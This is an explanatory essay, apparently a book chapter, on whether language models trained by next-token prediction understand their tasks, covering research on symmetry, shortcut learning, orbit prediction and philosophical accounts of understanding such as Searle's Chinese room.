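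Real training text is so varied that few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues therefore proved a version of the argument for very rare prompts. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They started with a source of text that has this ability and changed its preferred answer after a few long prompts. Longer prompts are rarer, so with long enough prompts, the changed version's expected loss can be as close as one likes to the original's, even though it lacks the ability on those prompts. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce exactly this model, but the proof shows that models with nearly the same loss can behave very differently on some prompts.

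The same reasoning undermines the claim that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues, as Kelly did about "pattern-matching", that the phrase describes the training and not the procedure that results. One of its examples is Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts line breaks. The model represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating the curve.

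### Rare cases

Some failures occur in training but hardly affect the loss. Suppose a certain kind of problem comes up once in a million tokens, and a model's loss on it is 5 nats higher than it should be (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). The cost is

5 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats per token.

Raising the probability of a common word from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats each time the word is correct. If this happens once in 4,000 tokens, the improvement lowers the average loss as much as solving the rare problem completely.

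However, an error can affect training even if it has little effect on the average loss. In 15.1 trillion tokens, the amount of text in the first stage of training for the largest K2-Horizon model, the problem would come up about 15 million times. Each time, the error would produce a large gradient. The total loss from these errors would be about 75 million nats, or nearly 14 megabytes, so an ideal compressor would include a rule of a few kilobytes that fixed them. The argument from rarity is stronger for a problem that comes up once in a trillion tokens, since the same text would contain only about 15 examples.

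Averaging can also hide errors within a single long answer. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.) They proved that if a transformer copies every prefix of some infinite sequence correctly and with near-certainty, then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly with an average loss close to zero. For example, if a model gives one correct bit in 10,000 a probability of 0.01, that bit adds only about 0.0005 to the average. In the limit, the training signal from the wrongly copied string also disappears.

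Copying has a simple symmetry: flipping the last bit of the input should flip the last bit of the output. Veličković and colleagues had transformers copy strings of zeros, some ending in a single 1. As the strings grew, a small transformer became less and less likely to copy the final 1, even as its average losses on the two kinds of string converged. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, with more noise. The theorem covers most current transformer designs, so no such model can confidently copy one endless sequence and also respect this kind of symmetry at every length. It gives no length at which failures must begin, and a good model might fail only on strings longer than any that people use.

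### The path-star task

Next-token training can also fail on ordinary examples of a task. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle to show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths of equal length lead outwards from a central dot. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the centre and the far end of one path. The model has to write out that path, starting from the centre. The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, because only one route leads from the far end to the centre.

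During training, a model predicts each dot after seeing the correct dots before it. Once it has seen the first step along the path, it can find each later dot by looking up the one connection that leads onwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The cheat works for every dot except the first one after the centre, where the model has to choose between the paths. Once a model has learned the cheat, that dot is the only one for which it still needs to learn the backward method.

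Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a network with a different design, on 200,000 puzzles each. The models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same size and shape they did no better than picking a path at random, so their accuracy with five paths was about 20 percent. To check for the cheat, the researchers supplied a random first step. The models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

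The cheat respects the obvious symmetries of the puzzle. Following a connection works the same way however the dots are named or the list is ordered, and so does choosing a path at random. So a test of whether the models stayed consistent when the puzzle was rewritten might have missed their failure to solve it.

The same networks could learn the puzzle when the researchers changed the training. When trained to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, even networks without previous training solved it, because every step was then a simple lookup. The researchers also tried hiding the earlier dots of the answer during training, which made the cheat impossible. Most of the networks then failed to fit the training data at all, but on some of the easier graphs they learned a method that worked on new puzzles.

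In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) had models memorise the connections of one huge graph during training, instead of putting a new graph in each prompt. They also trained the models to give the first step towards the far ends of 75 percent of the paths, and tested them on the rest. With graphs of up to 50,000 dots, transformers and Mamba networks chose the right first step as much as 100 percent of the time. Some paths were ten steps long, and the models never practised the steps in between.

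This happened because of how the networks stored the graph. A network represents each dot as a list of numbers, and after training, dots on the same path had similar lists. To choose the first step, the network only had to find the neighbour of the centre whose numbers most resembled those of the goal. The similarity appeared even when the researchers trained a network only on single connections, so that nothing in the training directly rewarded learning which dots shared a path.

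This is some of the best evidence that next-token training can produce structure that goes beyond its examples, and it counts against the idea that training simply favours short rules. For graphs like these, Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculated that a plain table of connections takes at most about twice as much information as the structured version, and sometimes no more. They also ruled out that the table is harder to find, since on tiny graphs gradient descent could store the connections as a table in two steps but took about 100 to learn the structured version. The networks had room for a table, because they could learn one when the researchers froze the lists of numbers. In a much simpler network, they traced the structure to gradient descent gradually filtering out fine detail, but they don't explain why full-sized transformers learn the structured version instead of a table.

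### Planetary orbits

The most direct test of whether good prediction leads to a general law used planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and tides:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation.

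They then gave the model a little further training to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a model which already used Newton's law would need only a few examples. Its predictions were poor. When a program searched for formulas that matched the model's predicted forces, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance, and one of those was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

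A law of gravity should be the same in every sample, and the model's force predictions clearly lacked that invariance. What this shows about its grasp of orbits is less clear. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explains that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well for predicting orbits, but that Newton's ideas also generalised to new tasks. Ellipses have the symmetries of orbit prediction. If an orbit is rotated, its ellipse rotates with it. So a model that fitted ellipses could respect every symmetry of the task without containing a law of force, and the experiment mainly tests whether learning one task helps with another.

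Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where next-token training teaches a model which moves are legal. They gave several networks small artificial tasks in which the answer depended only on the position on the board. One score measured invariance, meaning whether a network gave the same answer to different lists of moves that led to the same position. A second measured whether it avoided excessive invariance by giving different answers for different positions. For the transformer, training on Othello games left the first score at about 0.70 and lowered the second from 0.84 to 0.62. The networks tended to confuse positions with the same legal moves, as one would expect if they had learned only what they needed to predict legal moves.

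This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that an Othello model used a "mine or yours" board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether similar models would use the board when learning something else from a few examples, and they mostly didn't.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that details of the planetary experiment caused the failure. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, it had learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers, added small random errors to the earlier positions during training so that the model learned to handle errors in its own predictions,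 and varied how many earlier positions it received.

A model that saw 100 earlier positions carried precise information about the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler's method requires, but only approximate information about the force. A model that saw only two carried precise information about the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, for short intervals Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²,

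and the acceleration comes from the force. These measurements show only that the information was present, not that the model used it, and the simulated systems were simpler than the original ones. But the model with the longer view also predicted orbits more accurately. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant rejecting the one that had found something like Newton's law.

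### Extending a symmetry to new classes

A child who has turned toys over in every direction can usually recognise an upside-down chair without having seen one before. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) asked whether ordinary networks can extend a symmetry in this way. They rotated pictures of handwritten digits to eight angles and trained image classifiers on every combination of digit and angle except one, such as an upright 5. The classifiers did well on new pictures of the combinations they had seen but much worse on the missing one. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help.

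Accuracy on the missing angle rose steadily as the researchers added more angles to the training set. Their mathematical analysis explains this by showing that, in the limit of extremely wide networks, training amounts to judging a new picture by its similarity to the training pictures. An upright 5 is then easy to classify if slightly tilted 5s resemble it closely and other digits don't, so the orbit has to be dense and the classes have to be far apart. The network learns nothing general about rotation from seeing the other nine digits rotated. The exception is a network with the symmetry built into its design, which gets the missing cases right automatically.

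Perin and Deny's conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries their designers didn't build in is too strong as a claim about all networks and tasks. The small transformers that learned modular addition solved new sums by a method that closely followed the symmetry. The analysis of very wide networks also assumes that training hardly changes the internal representations, and the experiments on judging whether two objects are the same showed that networks rely on irrelevant detail under that condition. Perin and Deny's own networks were of ordinary width and still failed, so the problem is real for image classifiers of this kind. Their failure is weaker evidence about language models, which see a far greater variety of examples.

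### Varied examples

Adding rewritten examples to the training data changes which solutions have the lowest loss. Suppose the data contain every version of a problem equally often, always with the same correct answer y. Take any model p and average its probabilities over the versions to get an invariant model p̄. Because −log is a convex function,

−log p̄(y) ≤ the average of −log p(y | g·x) over all g in G.

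So making a model invariant never raises its loss on such data. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on one version and 0.1 on another has an average loss of 1.20, while a model that gives it 0.5 on both has a loss of 0.69. If the data contained only the first version, the uneven model would have the lower loss, 0.11.

In practice, partial coverage can be enough, as it was for Tahmasebi and Weber's small line-counting transformer. The networks that memorised large path-star graphs also needed some variety, since they learned to find paths only if the training data gave each connection in both directions. But Perin and Deny cite evidence that networks trained on transformed examples can lose the symmetry on unfamiliar kinds of input. They also cite proofs that perfect coverage produces the symmetry even on those inputs, but only in the average of many networks.

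### Written-out reasoning

Writing out the steps of a solution can make a hard task learnable. Suppose a solution takes five steps and a network might try any of ten operations at each. If training checks only the final answer, and a single wrong step spoils it, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations to search. If the training text shows the result of every step, the network can learn each step separately and has at most 50 possibilities to search in total. The reversed path-star task is an example, since each dot is one easy step from the last. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite proofs of similar results.

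The order of the text matters, though. In the original path-star task, the answer also showed every dot on the path, but only after the model had to make the difficult choice. The ordinary writing that models learn from often puts a conclusion before the work that led to it. A textbook may state a theorem before its proof, and Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a novelist may have to plan the backstory before writing the conflict that comes first on the page.

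Training on written steps can also narrow down which rule a model learns. Many rules give the right sums for short numbers, but fewer also get every carry right. Lopez-Paz cites a proof that, under suitable conditions, this narrowing helps models generalise to unfamiliar inputs. Jiang and Zhai's tests of GPT-5.4 on lines of people are strong evidence that a model is more consistent when it reasons at length before answering, but they don't show whether training on reasoning changed the model's immediate answers.

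### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Unlike next-token training, a reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to reproduce people's mistakes. The reward also doesn't depend on the wording of the solution, so a model can find a method that no text in its training data describes. Williamson credits post-training as a whole, including reinforcement learning, with turning a raw predictor into something that can write working code and sometimes correct mathematics.

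The evidence that it also produces respect for symmetry is less direct. Models trained to reason in this way are among the most consistent on rewritten problems, but they differ from other models in size, data and the time they spend on each answer. Thomas and Thomas still found some inconsistency when they reworded theorems for DeepSeek R1.

Rewarding only the final answer constrains a model's method no more than the next-token loss does, so the first-name rule would still get the full reward on puzzles that always start with the tallest person. Developers could prevent this by rewriting the puzzles, or by giving the reward only when a model answers several versions correctly. Lopez-Paz suggests something similar for questions with no answer key. The model would answer a question from several perspectives and train on what the answers have in common. If they had nothing in common, it would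 decline to answer. Lopez-Paz sketches this method without experiments. The model would also choose the perspectives, so it would train on any error that appeared in all its answers.

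## Rival accounts of understanding

Suppose a model adds correctly in every format. It gives 95 for "36 + 59", for "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" and for the same sum in Roman numerals. But when someone asks why schoolchildren carry a 1 in this sum, its reply makes no sense. Does it understand addition?

Under the output reading, a model that always adds correctly understands addition. Under the solution reading, it understands addition if it uses one mechanism that treats all sums alike, but not if it uses a patchwork of narrow rules that happens to cover every case. Neither reading requires the model to explain carrying, which is a different task from adding. Other accounts of understanding have their own conditions, and under some of them the answer for this model is different.

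### Abilities and internal models

*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, sorts these accounts into two main kinds. Ability-based accounts equate understanding with what a system can do, while model-based accounts equate it with what the system has inside, such as a representation of how one quantity depends on another. Either kind can add a requirement about the system's history or conscious experience. The output reading is ability-based, and the solution reading adds a model-based condition to it.

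The review compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of real measurements. EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test LOOK-UP is right 83 percent of the time and EQUATION only 76 percent, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who holds a model-based account, or who tests abilities on times missing from the table, will prefer EQUATION.

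This example is awkward for the symmetry definition. EQUATION has a simple symmetry, since doubling the time always multiplies the distance by four. Its actual task lacks that symmetry because the objects fall through air. A defender can reply that EQUATION understands falling in a vacuum. That seems right, but the definition doesn't explain why understanding the vacuum case should help anyone understand the real one. Philosophers similarly dispute whether understanding has to rest on true representations, given how useful frictionless planes are in physics.

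Chen and colleagues advise people to specify which system they mean and what it is supposed to understand, rather than defending any one account. Specifying what is understood resolves much of the puzzle about the adding model, which can understand addition without understanding carrying. Specifying the system matters because a model that passes every sum to a calculator may not be able to add at all on its own, even though the model and calculator together add correctly.

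The two kinds of account may overlap. To test an ability, an examiner has to decide which features of a problem are relevant and which invariances should hold, so an ability-based test may already contain assumptions about what a good internal model would represent. The symmetry definition at least makes those assumptions explicit by listing the admissible transformations.

### Grasping connections

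Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, which they trace to Wittgenstein among others, that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models and match each to a mechanism.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. Its mechanism is a feature, a direction in the space of a model's internal values that stands for one thing or property. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the bridge's name, to phrases like "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it. Under the symmetry definition, this feature is invariant under redescription but not excessively invariant, because it reaches its highest values only for that bridge. The adding model would have something similar if "36", "thirty-six" and "XXXVI" all activated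 the same feature.

*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting features in ways that match the facts. Certain layers store these links in their parameters, so that when the bridge feature is active, they also activate a feature for being in San Francisco. A model can also update its representation of the world as it reads, as the Othello model did with its board. A defender of the symmetry definition would treat such facts like the list of capitals, as things to know rather than to understand, but Beckmann and Queloz count a network of such facts as a kind of understanding.

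*Principled understanding* replaces many stored facts with the rule behind them. It relies on a circuit, a group of components that together carry out one reusable computation. The main example is the network that learned modular addition. The adding model has this kind of understanding if it adds using such a circuit, whether or not it can explain carrying. So for addition, this account and the solution reading usually agree.

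The two accounts can disagree when a model contains several mechanisms. In work that Beckmann and Queloz cite, researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of simple arguments, but other mechanisms respond to content and can override it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument in which apples are institutions than one in which they are fruits. Replacing a term throughout an argument doesn't affect its validity, so the model's answers break a symmetry that one of its circuits respects. This is a failure on the output reading, but on the other account the model has some principled understanding that doesn't always show in its answers.

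Beckmann and Queloz still think such a model deserves less trust than a person who understands. They argue that people can override their rules of thumb and try to explain many facts by a few principles, while a language model is more like a huge committee whose members mostly work alone. The contrast is somewhat generous to people, since few of those in the experiment on everyday reasoning realised that the stew would get colder. But it does identify a difference that correct sums can't reveal, between sums produced by one general circuit and sums produced by many narrow rules.

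### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition that could apply to people, machines or organisations. A system understands a property of some target when:

- it contains an internal model that is adequate for its purpose;
- the model tracks the property without memorising it;
- stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target, such as fixed rules for turning text into tokens and scores into answers;
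- the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

One of Freeborn's tests for memorisation is nearly the symmetry definition. Let ω be a situation and p̂(ω) the system's prediction for it. Then

p̂(π(ω)) ≈ p̂(ω), for every π in Π,

where Π is a set of changes that preserve whatever determines the property. The changes might alter the background of a photograph or, in a symbolic task, be symmetries. Freeborn accepts that the choice of Π depends on one's interests, so the account has the same circularity as the symmetry definition.

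On this account, though, respecting symmetry is only one test of one condition for understanding, and a model only has to respect it approximately. Understanding also comes in degrees, and it increases as predictions stay stable over a wider set of changes. A chess engine that rates mirrored positions slightly differently can therefore still understand chess, which is a better result than the strict symmetry definition gives.

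The bridge principles also help settle which components belong to the system. A component belongs if its designers fixed it before use, it runs automatically, and it contributes to what the system can do. By this standard, a system that understands addition can include a built-in calculator, or a program that averages a model's answers over many rewritings of the input.

### A doughnut and an orbit

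Freeborn's first example is a small network that learned the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The torus consists of all the points where

F(x, y, z) = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.49

is zero. F is negative inside the dough and positive outside it. At (2, 0, 0), in the middle of the dough, F is −0.49, and at the origin, in the middle of the hole, it is 3.51. The network had 4,481 parameters and trained on the value of F at 262,144 separate points. Nothing in the training data mentioned holes, but the surface where the trained network's output is zero was a single closed surface with exactly one hole. Freeborn concludes that the network has a structural understanding of this property.

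This standard is easy to meet. The training points were only about 0.11 apart and the hole is 2.6 across, so a reasonably accurate fit would almost certainly include the hole. The network also can't output the number of holes, so a separate program extracts the surface and counts them. Freeborn's main text treats this program as part of the system, but a footnote describes the extraction as the human investigator's tool. If it is only a tool, the system doesn't meet the fourth condition.

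The symmetry definition leads to a different conclusion about the torus. Turning the torus about its central axis leaves F unchanged, but the network builds its surface from flat pieces, so its output changes slightly and it respects the symmetry only approximately. It still gets the number of holes exactly right, because small dents don't add or remove holes. Under Freeborn's account, a system can get credit for one property of a shape at a time, while the symmetry definition applies to a whole task.

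Freeborn also trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted a curve to the planet's position in the sky and captured some real regularities, but it did not represent an orbit. The other was limited to elliptical orbits around the Sun and found an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse is from a circle) of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. The second system has a better model of the orbit, but its designer had built in the elliptical shape.

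The adding model meets all four conditions if it doesn't rely on memorised sums. It doesn't need to explain anything, because Freeborn accepts tacit understanding, like that of a physicist who catches a ball without calculating its path.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn thinks that deep learning often produces real but fractured understanding. A trained network more often has a patchwork of local methods than the few explicit, widely applicable principles that scientists hope for. These methods are expressed in internal variables that don't match the natural ones, and a small change to an input can move it from a patch that works to one that doesn't. Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks have plenty of room for patchworks. Gradient descent improves a network step by step, so it tends to reach a patchwork before a unified solution. Once the loss is low, training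 puts little pressure on the network to reorganise.

Freeborn describes the difference with a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" when evidence for one part of it gives no support to the others. A table of sums is monstrous because a right answer to 36 + 59 is no reason to expect a right answer to 46 + 49. But in a model that respects a symmetry, one right answer guarantees all the others in the orbit. So even people who reject the symmetry definition of understanding can use it to measure how unified a model's understanding is.

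The hypothesis describes a tendency. Freeborn treats modular addition as an exception, where the penalty on large parameters pushed the network towards a general rule. The evidence comes from small networks and other researchers' findings, including the fractured picture of a skull. Freeborn leaves a full treatment of language models for later work.

### Compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression", and many computer scientists agree. Queloz and Beckmann, who proposed the three-part scheme, disagree. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) says that a system understands a domain when it has a mental model of the domain's structure that helps it predict and compress the data. On this view, compression is a result of understanding, not the same thing.

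A model M compresses data D when

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D),

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits, L(D | M) is the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained, and L(D) is the length of the data without a model. Take all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each answer needs about 7.6 bits, so a full list needs about 76,000. The school method needs a table of digit sums, with and without a carry from the previous column. That is 200 entries of about 4.3 bits, or 860 bits in all, plus some short instructions. It leaves nothing unexplained, and it works for longer numbers too.

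A shorter description of the data is not enough for understanding. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who copies Brahe's planetary records in shorthand. The shorthand and Kepler's laws are both shorter than the records, but only Kepler's laws help predict where Venus will be. The stenographer exploits regularities in the notation, while Kepler exploited regularities in the motion of the planets. Because the same data contain many kinds of structure, the amount of compression doesn't show which kind a system has grasped. Similarly, a program could shorten a list of sums by replacing "plus" with "+", but this wouldn't help it solve a new sum.

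Even a program that makes zip files is sensitive to some structure, such as repeated strings of letters. Queloz and Beckmann accept this. They think the useful question about a language model is what its compression captures, which might be the wording of the text, the grammar of the language or the situation the text describes.

A very short model can also be a bad one. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if" with a single symbol, ↑, where A ↑ B means that A and B are not both true. This makes the vocabulary as small as possible, but "A or B" becomes

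(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B),

and ordinary arguments become very hard to follow. L(M) falls while L(D | M) rises. But for someone studying logic itself, the fact that one symbol is enough is a real discovery. So the value of a compression depends on the task, as the list of admissible transformations does.

The symmetry definition resolves the question about the stenographer directly, because the structure that matters is whatever determines the right answers. But the compression account applies to regularities that aren't symmetries, and it can rank models that are equally correct. If two models add perfectly and one uses a much shorter method, that one understands addition more deeply on the compression account, while the two are equal on the output reading.

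### The ability to explain

On some views, the adding model does not understand its task at all. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the philosopher Henk de Regt has claimed that understanding a phenomenon is simply having an explanation of it. They disagree. They think people who understand something can usually explain it, but they treat this ability as a sign of understanding and hold that the mental model is what makes it understanding.

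They also suggest that people care so much about this sign because it is quick to check. People constantly have to decide whom to trust and learn from, and asking for an explanation takes less time than watching whether someone can cope with unfamiliar problems. This gives people a reason to keep their understanding in a form they can display and teach, such as a few clear principles. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't need such a form, so Queloz and Beckmann expect its understanding to be opaque. The adding model fits this description, since it may understand addition but can't show that it does or teach anyone else.

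Good explanations are a sign of understanding in people because it is hard to give them consistently without understanding. They are a less reliable sign in language models, whose training text is full of explanations. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, though it had reached the answer in other ways. A model's explanation of carrying therefore doesn't show that it adds that way, and a model that gives no explanation may still be able to add.

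The symmetry definition doesn't fit explanation well, which is a limitation because people often judge understanding by explanations. A defender of the definition could treat explaining as a separate task with its own symmetries. For example, an explanation of the carry in 36 + 59 should change in a predictable way when the sum becomes 47 + 38. But under the definition, a task has one correct answer for each input, and a question like "Why do we carry?" has many good answers, some better for a child and others for a mathematician.

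### The Chinese room

The accounts so far all allow a program to understand something if it has the right structure or abilities. The philosopher John Searle denied this in a 1980 paper. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in Chinese messages. The person follows the instructions, which refer only to the shapes of the characters, and passes back replies that seem to come from a fluent speaker. The person still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer also only manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He would deny that the adding model understands anything, since his paper says that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing".

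Block's machine, which stores a reply to every possible conversation, differs from Searle's case because we can exclude it by requiring a better method. Searle's book could contain any method, including one that follows every symmetry of the task. If the messages are height puzzles in Chinese, the book might contain the two-stage program, written as rules for copying characters into two columns. That program satisfies the solution reading, but the person carrying it out doesn't know that the puzzles are about people or height.

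The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. Freeborn's account allows this, because the system that understands can be spread over several components. Searle responded by having the person memorise the book, so that the whole system is inside the person, who still doesn't understand a word. Defenders can say that the memorised program is a second system in the same head, whose understanding the person doesn't share. Neither side has a test that would settle this. Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the intuition may come from experience, since reading Chinese presumably feels different to a Chinese speaker than following the book does to the person in the room.

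Searle's Chinese room thought experiment shows that someone can carry out a computation with all the right symmetries without knowing what the symbols refer to. It doesn't prove that no program understands anything, because it is at least coherent to reply that the whole system understands even if the person doesn't.

### Form and meaning

If you replace "taller" with "older" and "shorter" with "younger" in a height puzzle, you get an age puzzle with exactly the same structure. A program that solves one can solve the other in the same way, so respecting the symmetries of height puzzles can't show that a model knows what height is.

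In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more generally that a system trained on text alone can't learn meaning. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and text contains only the expressions. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an underwater cable through which two people on separate islands exchange messages. It becomes so good at predicting the messages that it can pretend to be one of the people. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus couldn't give useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

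One reply is that filling in missing words can teach a great deal about the world. Queloz and Beckmann recount an example from Ilya Sutskever in which the blank is the name of the culprit at the end of a detective story. To fill it reliably, a model has to work out who lied and who had a motive. General text also separates height from age, because people keep getting older after they stop getting taller. These examples are a good answer to the claim that text teaches only which words go together, and present models can give useful advice about many things they have never encountered. But they show only that text can teach how things are related. Bender and Koller could still ask what makes the model's words refer to real people and real bears.

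Some philosophers answer that question by looking at history. People today can refer to Napoleon because a chain of speakers connects them to him. Chen and colleagues describe the view that language models join the same chain through the people who wrote their training text. Critics reply that joining the chain requires senses or communicative intentions, which they say language models lack. Beckmann and Queloz mention another approach, in which an internal state has the function of representing something because training selected that state for its effects. If the bridge feature has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, its activation for something else is a mistake. This gives the model's states a standard of correctness, which is part of what reference requires.

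The symmetry definition is compatible with all of these views because it doesn't cover reference. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an AI therapist learns about a patient called Alex over many conversations. A second Alex, whom the therapist has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the therapist in the same internal state. The therapist's answers and internal computations would be the same in both cases, so no test of symmetry could tell the two cases apart, even though one may want to say that the therapist understands only the first Alex.

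Many current models train on images or use tools that connect them to the world, so Bender and Koller's premise that models learn from text alone no longer applies to them. Searle's argument would still apply, because images also reach the program as numbers. Arithmetic is the easiest case for those who think structure is enough for understanding, since most of what there is to know about 36 is how it relates to other numbers. Even so, someone who could do every written sum but couldn't count 36 apples would not fully understand the number.

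### Understanding and consciousness

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires conscious experience. Chen and colleagues report that earlier discussions tended to dismiss the idea, but that some recent authors take it more seriously because of the role of imagination. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth seems to understand this more deeply after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, perhaps in a way that a being without experience could not. Similarly, fully understanding someone who is grieving plausibly requires some experience of what grief is like.

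The feeling of understanding, however, is a poor guide to actual understanding, since people often feel that they understand something and then can't answer questions about it. Experience might also cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps nobody can form a good internal model of love without having been in love, but on this view the understanding would still consist in the model. Whether experience is part of understanding may depend on the subject. It seems to add little or nothing to a complete grasp of addition, but it could more plausibly add something to an understanding of grief.

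Whether a system meets the symmetry definition doesn't by itself show whether it has experiences or moral status. The two-stage program for height puzzles meets the definition in a few lines of code, and nobody has reason to think that those lines feel anything or that deleting them would wrong them. A dog can't solve height puzzles, but it can suffer. Whether an AI system has experiences is a separate question, and researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience. People who think that understanding requires experience can't set that question aside, because on their view trying to build a machine that understands means trying to build one that feels. Chen and colleagues note that this would raise the question of what people owe to such a machine.
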